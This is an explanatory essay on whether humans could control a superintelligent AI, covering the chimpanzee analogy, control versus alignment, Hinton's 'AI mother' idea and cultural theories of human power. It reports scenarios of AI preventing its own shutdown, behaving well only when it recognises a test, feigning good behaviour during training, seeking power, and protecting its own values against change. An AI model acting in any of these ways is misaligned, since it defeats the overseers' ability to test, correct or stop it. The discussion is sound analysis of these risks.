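# Can Humans Control Systems Smarter Than Themselves? The Chimpanzee Comparison and the Lessons of Complex Technology

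## The two arguments and what "control" and "smarter" mean

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One of its central questions is whether people could control an AI system more intelligent than themselves. This usually means a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, considered keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off their power at strategic moments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) quotes Turing's passage on this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and notes that Turing had little faith in the idea.

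One argument is that people would lose control of systems smarter than themselves, because they would be to those systems as chimpanzees are to humans. The other is that people can control something despite not understanding much of it, since they already run computers, reactors and companies that no one person fully understands. Both arguments depend on what counts as control and what it means for one party to be smarter than another.

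### The arguments step by step

The first argument runs as follows:

1. Humans control chimpanzees, tigers and other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. In general, when one party is far more intelligent than another, the more intelligent party ends up in charge.
3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore humans will lose control of a superintelligence.

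The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected many statements of this kind, including the remark that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave a fuller version called the "second species" argument, which is closely related to what Russell calls the gorilla problem. Ngo argues that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AI systems will eventually do such things better. If those systems then do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

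Defenders of this argument have to show that premise 2, the general rule, is true. Their evidence comes mostly from the rise of one species over others, but chimpanzees did not design humans or have a switch to stop them. The conclusion of the tiger remark is only that people might cede control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who likes the second species argument as a short way to explain the risk, calls it "very far from airtight logic" in a passage that AI Impacts, a research group, reproduces on its wiki.

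Ngo's version also includes the condition that the AI systems do not want to obey, which the four steps leave out. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, thinks people would lose control even without that condition. He gives three reasons in *Control Inversion* (2025). First, control sets people against an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for human control to be meaningful. Third, competition among developers pushes them to delegate more and more. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that each version met its requirements, but this would mean reversing nearly all current practice.

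The second argument is more modest:

1. People already govern computers, reactors, firms and markets that no single person fully understands.
2. They do so by means of simplified descriptions, limits and checks, which do not require full understanding.
3. People can use means of the same kind on AI systems, including systems smarter than the people who use them.
4. Therefore not understanding an AI system in full does not rule out controlling it.

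Premise 3 is the one that needs defending here, because a sufficiently capable AI system might look for gaps in its operators' procedures. A reactor can surprise its operators, but it does not look for such gaps.

As stated, the two conclusions are compatible. People could understand a system fairly well and still lose control of it because it outmanoeuvred them or acted before they could. Russell complains that those who think the risk is negligible have not explained why superintelligent AI will necessarily remain under human control. His complaint is fair against anyone who uses the second argument as reassurance, but someone who claims only that control remains possible does not need to explain why it is guaranteed.

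Premise 2 of the first argument and premise 3 of the second are both causal claims, and disputes over such claims are typical of the subject. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two camps differed mainly over causal claims and forecasts. For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, cases where a less capable party kept or failed to keep control of a more capable one are relevant evidence.

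### What control requires

Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" by five properties. The table applies them to a thermostat and to a hired expert, a tax adviser.

| Property | Owner of a thermostat | Client of a tax adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Knows that the heating starts when the room falls below the set temperature | Asks for the reasons behind the advice and takes some of them on trust |
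| Goal modification | Turns the dial | Asks for a quiet life with the tax office in place of the lowest possible bill |
| Behavioural boundaries | Sets a maximum temperature | Forbids the adviser to file anything without a signature |
| Decision override | Switches the heating on by hand | Rejects a recommendation |
| Emergency shutdown | Cuts the power | Dismisses the adviser, perhaps with a case half finished |

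The thermostat's owner has all five properties without knowing how the sensor works. The client formally has all five, but the power to override is limited because a client who cannot assess the advice does not know which recommendations to reject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same weakness in the supervision of AI, where a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately.

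An organisation may have the authority to switch a system off but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar possibility for a superintelligence that has worked its way into power grids and financial networks, since switching it off could disrupt a whole society. Russell expects a superintelligence to foresee the attempt and prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective once switched off. He compares relying on shutdown to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison assumes that the system can act on what it foresees, which requires access and resources as well as intelligence.

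Control requires being able to act in time as well as having authority. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight and treat control as something people exercise beforehand or while a system is running. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre illustrates the problem of pace with a willing employee who works a thousand times faster than the employer. The employee has to wait hours or days for each answer, and so starts to settle questions alone. *Control Inversion* uses a similar example, in which a chief executive lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Control in the full sense is therefore the ability to set a system's aims, limit what it does, overrule it and stop it, reliably and in time.

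That definition leaves out comprehension, the first of Aguirre's properties. The omission matters because, if control required full understanding by definition, the second argument would fail before anyone looked at a case. Aguirre asks for less than full understanding in the interview, where comprehension means knowing what the system is and is not doing, and why. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists comprehension, instruction and control as three separate human capabilities. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when people have failed to understand the system or to instruct it in the normal way. Its standard example is unplugging the machine. It seems best to treat comprehension as something that helps with control and is needed in different amounts in different cases.

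A different approach drops the relation between controller and machine altogether. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements in their account:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
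- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

On this view, humanity might keep control of its food supply without controlling the AI systems around it. It could also lose control to systems far below superintelligence, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group may control a situation over which another has lost control. This wider definition captures more of what people care about, but the narrower one fits the two arguments better because both concern people's control over a particular system.

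### Control and alignment

An AI system is aligned when its aims fit those of the people it serves, whether or not they could overrule it. Aguirre uses two relationships to distinguish alignment from control. Parents are usually aligned with their children and try hard to keep them safe, but the children do not control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about almost everything and still follow orders.

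*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, points out that writers on AI often blur the distinction between control and alignment. Some do so on purpose. According to Chin and colleagues, Russell frames the control problem as the difficulty of getting capable systems to reliably act on human intentions, which is close to what others call alignment. The distinction matters to Aguirre because he thinks a superintelligence could no more be under human control than General Motors could be under the control of a fern, so people would probably need alignment to survive.

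Even if the first argument is sound, it therefore supports only the conclusion that humans would lose control, and a further premise about the system's goals is needed to conclude that the result would be catastrophic. People might live well under a superintelligence that cared about them, as children do under good parents, though they would have no remedy if it stopped caring.

### Building, understanding and governing

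Someone may be able to build, understand or govern a system without being able to do the other two. Astronomers understand the sunrise well enough to predict it to the minute but cannot change it. Brewers governed yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Chin and colleagues observe that a teacher can be in control of a class, and a political party of a country, without the physical controls that operators have in a nuclear power plant.

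AI developers are unusual in building something they do not understand. A modern AI system is mostly an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that come from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre says that researchers are not much better at reading these numbers than at discerning thoughts by looking inside a brain. Developers still have some power over a system because they supply its hardware, set its permissions and decide when to release it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts these as important means of control, provided the people responsible have enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity.

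Aguirre asks in the same essay how people can control something that they "can neither understand nor predict". People can sometimes predict something without understanding it. Brewers did not understand yeast, but they could predict what it would do, and that was enough for their purposes. Engineers also rely on prediction when they use an abstraction, a simplified description that leaves out a system's inner workings but still lets its user predict what they need to know. An abstraction of an AI system would have to rest largely on how the system behaves in tests, and an AI system, unlike yeast, may recognise that it is being tested. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. If a system behaved well only when it recognised a test, an abstraction based on its test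 results would be wrong about its behaviour in actual use, which is what users need to predict.

### Why "smarter" is not one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects to the word "smarter" in the first argument. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than people overall. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. No one has found a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

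Russell replies with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", whose survival depends on human restraint. Russell concedes that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this makes anyone safe. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten (2017) answers Kelly differently. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and every major league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them. Similarly, one party can be smarter than another without any common scale if it is ahead on every dimension. Russell's point is more useful for the first argument because it doesn't require one party to be ahead on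 every dimension, but it leaves open which abilities gave humans power over chimpanzees.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with Kelly that intelligence does not fit on a single scale, but they do not take the same comfort from this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Combining the many possible goals and environments into one score requires weighting them, and any set of weights is arbitrary because another, about as plausible, would give a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with surprising errors, sometimes within a single field. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, and the mistake alone does not show that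 the system lacks broad ability. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not show that a system has broad ability.

The strangeness of AI systems complicates both arguments. Premise 3 of the first argument has to become a claim about the particular abilities that let one party gain and keep power over another. The second argument can't rely on a shortcut that works with human experts. A client can assume that an adviser who handles hard cases will also handle easy ones, but someone overseeing an AI system can't assume this and has to check the easy cases too.

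Methods of measuring AI are moving in the same direction. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises comparisons between AI and a single human average, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring systems on ten cognitive faculties by the percentage of people they outperform on each. Specialised programs surpassed the best human chess players long ago, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes in a way that no biologist can. Among general-purpose systems, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) found that factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) were among the weakest. This ranking compares a system's abilities with one another, so it does not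 show which of them fall short of an expert's.

Control depends on the capability gap, which is how far a system exceeds its overseer at a given task. The gap can be wide for one task and absent for another. A system that knows far more than its overseers may still plan badly, and planning is one of the abilities it would most need to evade their control.

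## The chimpanzee comparison as an argument about power

Writers who compare humans with chimpanzees or gorillas make a claim about history as well as about AI. Whether the history supports their fears depends on how humans came to dominate the other apes and whether the same causes would apply to AI.

### How the comparison developed

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) traces human success to fairly small changes in the brain since humans' last common ancestor with the great apes. These changes let humans think abstractly, exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations better than any other species. Gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom argues that humans' fate would similarly depend on a superintelligence. The book's abstract also mentions one advantage humans have, which is making the first move.

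In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems design ever more capable AI systems. He complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. Chollet had also argued that exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power, because people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that by the same logic no human could walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets. This use of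 the comparison is easier to defend than Bostrom's, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But it shows only that Chollet's rule is unreliable, and leaves open whether AI systems would gain power over people.

Stuart Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

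Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, instead looks for cases in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one. In December 2024, he told BBC radio that there were very few and gave the example of a mother and her baby, according to *'Godfather of AI' demands strict regulations* (2024). By August 2025, he was calling a mother under her baby's control "the only model we have", as Matt Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said more loosely that nature offers "not many examples" and compared human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*.

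### Ruling and failing to control

Bostrom and Russell observe that gorillas depend on humans, attribute this to human intelligence, and base a prediction about machines on that explanation. Hardly anyone disputes the observation, but the explanation is open to argument. Even if intelligence did give humans this power, it may have done so only under conditions that would not hold for AI systems.

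Bostrom and Russell suggest that a much more intelligent party comes to rule a less intelligent one, whereas Hinton suggests that a less intelligent party can hardly ever control a more intelligent one. Both claims could be true, but it is also possible that neither party controls the other, as with the foxes and crows that share many cities. Some evidence counts against the claim about ruling but not against Hinton's.

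### One pair of species

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, objects that the usual comparison has a sample size of one. Its example is chimpanzees, which are presumably more intelligent than the leopards and lions they live alongside but do not reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and are sometimes killed by leopards. The author knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones or wipe them out, or in which the smartest animal in an area runs the local ecosystem. A qualitative divide may instead set humans apart from all other animals, and the author considers it an open question whether a similar divide would separate AI systems from humans.

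*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) makes the same point with mice. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Carlsmith adds that human control over other species has limits. City governments, for example, have fought rats for generations without getting rid of them.

A defender of the comparison can reply that intelligence brings power only above some threshold, which chimpanzees never reached. Readers of the forum post proposed several, including the ability to make better weapons than other animals have by nature, and the use of shelter and food storage. A threshold would explain why chimpanzees do not rule leopards while humans rule both. But it would also weaken the prediction about AI, because humans are already past it. Further intelligence might bring a great deal more power or only a little, and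 we can't tell which from a single crossing of the threshold.

A leopard can kill a chimpanzee, which shows that a less intelligent party can be dangerous to a more intelligent one. But a leopard cannot set the chimpanzee's aims or order it to stop, so the example does not support the hope that humans could control a superintelligence.

Another reader of the post used game theory to argue that the less intelligent party can sometimes do better than that. People who expect the smarter side to win often have games like chess in mind, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Many real conflicts are different because both sides lose badly if they fight. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled such conflicts in 1973 with the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth V, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or avoids a fight (Dove):

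- Two Hawks fight. Each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each can expect (V − C)/2.
- A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V, and the Dove gets nothing.
- Two Doves get V/2 each on average.

If p is the share of Hawks in the population, the two strategies do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p = V/C, provided that an injury costs more than the resource is worth. With a resource worth 2 and an injury that costs 10, a fifth of the animals play Hawk and the rest play Dove, and the mixture is stable. How clever the animals are makes no difference to the result.

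The same structure applies to two drivers on a collision course. If one has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, the other's best response is to swerve, even if the other is cleverer. A less intelligent party can therefore resist a more intelligent one if it has a threat that the other side believes and cannot remove. Chimpanzees have no such threat against humans. People have one against an AI system as long as they can shut it down, but a capable system might act before they make the threat credible. Even a successful threat only deters the other side in one encounter and does not give control over what it does afterward.

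### Where human power came from

The timing of human dominance is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence explains it. David Chapman, in a passage from his book *Better without AI* that a reader quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that made them powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence.

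Figures in Bostrom fit this account. In early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same growth took two centuries. In the modern economy it takes ninety minutes. Human brains did not grow between the first farms and the first factories, so something else must explain the acceleration. Bostrom attributes it to larger populations having more ideas, denser populations spreading them faster, and some people being able to specialise.

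Chapman overstates his case a little. Well before farming, humans had mastered fire, hunted large animals and settled Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Still, most of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees arose long after their brains diverged.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed the cultural explanation furthest. According to a summary of his book *The Secret of Our Success* by a reader of the forum post, chimpanzees not only have strong short-term memory but also match or beat people on some tests of reaction speed and at games that reward unpredictable moves. Humans are unusual in how well they learn by copying others and in the size of the groups that preserve knowledge. European explorers often struggled to survive where hunter-gatherers lived well, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make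 boats and other complex tools when their populations fell too low. Carlsmith likewise thinks that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Chollet made the same argument. He held that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that a smart human raised in the jungle is just "a hairless ape". Transpolitica lists three ways people hold off stronger animals: technology such as spears and tranquiliser guns, strength of numbers, and cunning. This list fits Chollet's view, since only cunning belongs to the individual.

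Culture cannot be the whole explanation, however, because chimpanzees do not acquire it even when people raise them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned many household habits but never learned to speak. Absorbing human culture seems to require a human brain, although that brain brings little power without the culture. Bostrom can accept this because he includes accumulating knowledge among the abilities that changes in the brain made possible.

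If power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools, an AI system should be compared with human civilisation as a whole, not with one clever person. A system that outscored every scientist on tests but had no money, equipment or allies would be in roughly the position of an explorer without local knowledge. Its access to such resources would matter as much as its intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly focus on limiting power rather than intelligence.

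Those who use the comparison reply that AI systems can also have culture, and can acquire it faster. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they start with much of what humanity has written down. One reader of the forum post notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas a trained AI system might be copied in seconds or minutes. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's estimate that computer processors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, and adds that AI systems can form groups and use technology, as humans do. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything that human players had worked out.

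Go is a favourable case for this reply because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. A new crop or medicine has to be tried in the world, where thinking faster does not make plants grow faster. The forum post raises another doubt. Humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees barely do, which is nearly a difference in kind. AI systems would accumulate it better than humans, but that is a difference of degree and may matter less. Neither doubt refutes the reply's main point, which is that AI systems start with the knowledge humans have accumulated and so do not have to repeat the long stretch of prehistory in which humans had large brains and little power.

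### Who shapes whom

Carlsmith considers another difference more important than the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. Developers choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward. Before releasing a system, they can test copies of it in thousands of invented situations and hold it back if it behaves badly. Bostrom's remark about the first move refers to this advantage.

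This advantage depends on how well the methods of shaping work. Carlsmith leaves open whether people's control over the process will be enough to get the results they want, and he finds the parallel between evolution and machine learning sobering. Evolution favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Training could similarly produce a system with a goal that only coincided with good behaviour during training.

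Hinton raised the same problem in his Toronto lecture. A standard method of training AI models rewards them for answers that people rate highly. According to Field, Hinton said that a system can learn to produce answers humans like without pursuing the goals they intended. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his earlier comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Feeding, training and watching the cub every day does not make the adult tiger safe.

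Dogs are a more hopeful example. People have bred them for more than ten thousand years, mostly keeping the animals that got on with humans, and dogs are now far safer to live with than wolves. But the breeders had thousands of generations to correct mistakes, and no wolf could work out what they were looking for and pretend to be tame so that they would breed it. A system more intelligent than its developers might deceive them in a similar way.

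Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, points to a difficulty that would remain even if training worked. A superintelligence would probably have options that people could never have thought of, and human concepts would fit those options badly. He imagines that ants had managed to align humans with ants' interests. Ants have no concept of a laboratory tank, so an instruction to keep their nests safe and well supplied with sugar would not settle whether a tank was acceptable.

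The ability to shape AI is therefore a good reason to doubt that humans will end up like gorillas, but its strength depends on how well training and testing work, and the gorillas' situation provides no evidence about that. Carlsmith bases his own concern on a different argument, that systems able to plan strategically would often have a reason to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such power-seeking by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent.

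### Does a baby control its mother?

A newborn can get an adult out of bed at night, but it has almost none of the powers that make up control. Hinton explains in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that babies have this influence because mothers evolved to find their crying unbearable and to get a hormonal reward for caring for them. The mother still decides where her baby lives and what it eats, and she takes it to be vaccinated even when it objects.

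The difference shows when a mother is too ill to care for her baby or does not want to, because crying harder may achieve nothing. Other adults, such as relatives, doctors or social workers, have to step in. Hinton mentions social pressure on mothers as well as instinct, so he seems to recognise that babies depend on more than their own cries. If the comparison carries over to AI, people might need other AI systems of similar ability to step in on their behalf, and would have to trust those systems too.

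Like the parents in Aguirre's example, the mother is better described as aligned with her baby than as under its control. Hinton's later wording supports this reading. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. The power to dismiss is part of control, and he proposes giving it up. Fortune reports that he thinks the idea of humans controlling the technology will stop being relevant once AI reaches superintelligence. His example thus suggests how people might live safely without control. It is not an exception to his general claim, and it was the only one he allowed.

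He also gives a reason to think the arrangement would last. He told the August 2025 conference that most caring AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is plausible for a system that cares about people in the right way from the start. But a system that cared about something slightly different would have the same reason to protect that, so if he is right, early mistakes are more serious.

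The mother's instinct evolved over millions of years because mothers share their genes with their babies, and those who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable ties an AI system's survival to that of the people it serves, so developers would have to create the attachment in some other way, and Hinton says it is not clear how. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, sees Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own plan to build fixed objectives and guardrails into AI systems. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*, his two essential guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. Empathy would produce alignment, while submission would preserve the human control that Hinton is prepared to give up.

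Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, told CNN that Hinton's framing is wrong and that people should never have to give up their dignity. She objects to people living like babies in the care of AI, even if the AI is kind.

*Are We Their Chimps?*, another forum post, offers a similar hope. It predicts that a superintelligence will identify with humans as its forerunners, much as people feel some kinship with chimpanzees, and gives the primatologist Jane Goodall as an example of where such feeling can lead. One reader replied that people care much more about other things and readily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom to get them. The reply seems right so far, since chimpanzees are endangered even though many people are fond of them.

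### Parasites, instincts and other candidates

If the baby is not really in control, a true exception has to be found elsewhere. Two *Guardian* readers, Withers and Burt (2025), thought Hinton had overlooked plenty of them. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, they bring up slavery, political oppression, and theorists who deny that people are masters even of themselves. In *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré reports that LeCun's example is a leader whose advisers are smarter than the leader. These cases all involve humans, whose abilities are broadly similar. Biology supplies cases with a much wider gap in ability.

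*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can reproduce sexually only inside cats. In laboratory experiments, infected rats and mice lose much of their natural fear of the smell of cats, which probably makes them easier to catch. The parasite has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of an animal that has one. But it changes only a narrow part of that behaviour, and it cannot give the rat a new task or correct it when something goes wrong. The effect also evolved without anyone intending it.

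A parasite with no intelligence can steer an intelligent animal, but this also depends on the animal not knowing what is happening or being unable to do anything about it. The rabies virus can make a dog aggressive and is present in its saliva, so the dog's bites spread the infection. Humans are vulnerable to rabies too, but once they understood how it spread, they developed vaccines for themselves and their dogs. It would not be safe to assume that a superintelligence would be ignorant of such control or unable to resist it.

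The human brain offers a closer parallel to what AI developers want. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure that fish also have, helps regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature, but it cannot plan a meal. The cortex, the brain's outer part, is far more capable and does most of the planning, yet people devote much of that planning to needs signaled by older systems such as the hypothalamus. LeCun has this sort of relationship in mind when he compares his guardrails to instincts and drives.

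In one respect, the older brain systems can even overrule the cortex. People can choose to hold their breath, but not until they die, because either the urge to breathe becomes too strong or they pass out and the brainstem restarts their breathing. This simple mechanism reliably overrides a much more sophisticated one because the cortex cannot switch it off.

Other drives are easier to overcome. Hunger strikers, for example, refuse food for a cause. For most of history people could resist their appetite but could do little to change it. Drugs such as semaglutide now make people less hungry, partly by acting on the brain's appetite systems. People gained this control by acquiring a tool that adjusts appetite signals, without the hypothalamus becoming any simpler or the cortex any more capable over the past century.

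## Whether a second gap like that between chimpanzee and human is possible

Chimpanzees cannot understand most of what humans do, and no amount of teaching would enable one to follow an argument about interest rates. Many people expect a second gap of this kind, with humans as unable to understand a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to understand humans. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early version of this prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that machines would run simulations much faster than people can think, and that the resulting world would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

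### Steps that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans cannot recur in the same way, because it came from two steps from nothing to something, each of which can be taken only once.

One step was symbolic language, in which words and other signs stand for complex concepts. It let humans go from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. Vinding also doubts that any refinement of biology could match the advance from knowing nothing about natural selection to understanding how life evolved.

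The other step was cumulative technology. Many animals use tools and some make them, but according to Vinding only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors. Humans once got energy only by digesting food, and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A superintelligence might harvest far more, but it would be extending an ability humans already have. Some primatologists think that chimpanzees also improve their tools a little over the generations. If so, this step started from almost nothing rather than from nothing.

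In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument against the idea that future minds will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. He says goldfish do not understand people mainly because they cannot understand anything abstract. Since people can think abstractly and have built whole sciences of the mind, they should be able to grasp "the general nature" of minds much more capable than their own. Hanson allows that the best account of such minds may need concepts nobody has developed yet, but he sees little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else. He gives the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious thought.

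Vinge and Hanson disagreed less than it first seemed. Vinge restated his claim in *Singularity* (1998), saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had little objection to that wording, and he accepted that future technology might make radically different styles of thinking possible.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Vinding quotes, applies the same reasoning to the extreme case of a computer built around a star to use its energy. People can already calculate how much computing such a machine could do before its star died. They also know that messages between two of these machines could not travel faster than light, and they can predict that parts of one machine would probably compete for its finite resources. People can therefore make predictions about something vastly larger than a human mind,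 but these predictions mostly concern what it could do rather than what it would do.

Even if a particular advance can happen only once, a different one might still follow. DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, shares Vinding's doubts about a second gap. A reader of DragonGod's post asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants shortly before humans appeared. The chimpanzee could have argued that its ancestors had already gone from having no tools to having some, and that this could not happen again. It would have been right, but it could not have inferred from this whether language was coming.

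Hanson's own account of human origins also makes a second gap harder to dismiss. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clear difference in its architecture. If a few modest improvements could produce something as new as language, a few more might produce something else equally new. To rule this out, Vinding and Hanson need a reason to think language was the last step of its kind, and computer science offers a possible one.

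### Universal machines

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads the symbol in one square, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square to the left or right. Machines with different sets of rules do different tasks, such as adding or sorting. Turing then showed that one set of rules is enough for all these tasks if the tape also holds a description of the machine to imitate. A machine that can do this is universal, or Turing complete. An ordinary laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory.

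Some machines are not universal. A machine with no tape and a fixed number of internal settings cannot check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, because it can track only a limited depth of nesting. More settings raise that limit, but it disappears only if the machine has unlimited memory, such as an endless tape. Once a machine has that tape, extra hardware such as a thousand processors may make it much faster, but does not let it compute anything it could not eventually have computed without them.

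Universality therefore guarantees that one universal machine can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. It does not guarantee:

- that the calculation will finish in a useful time;
- that any real machine has enough memory for it;
- that anyone will find the right program;
- that a program exists for every question (Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop);
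- that whoever carries out the steps will understand what they mean.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman compare humans to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each remember very little and react only to their neighbours. With enough cells, such a grid can imitate any computer, so its power depends on its size rather than on the complexity of each cell. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans passed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the Internet have connected people in a comparable way. By their estimate, the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in the scale of the economy and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure, with the same brains that hunter-gatherers had. They do not think the evidence supports a second threshold, which people assume when they expect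 AI to leave humans behind as humans left other animals behind.

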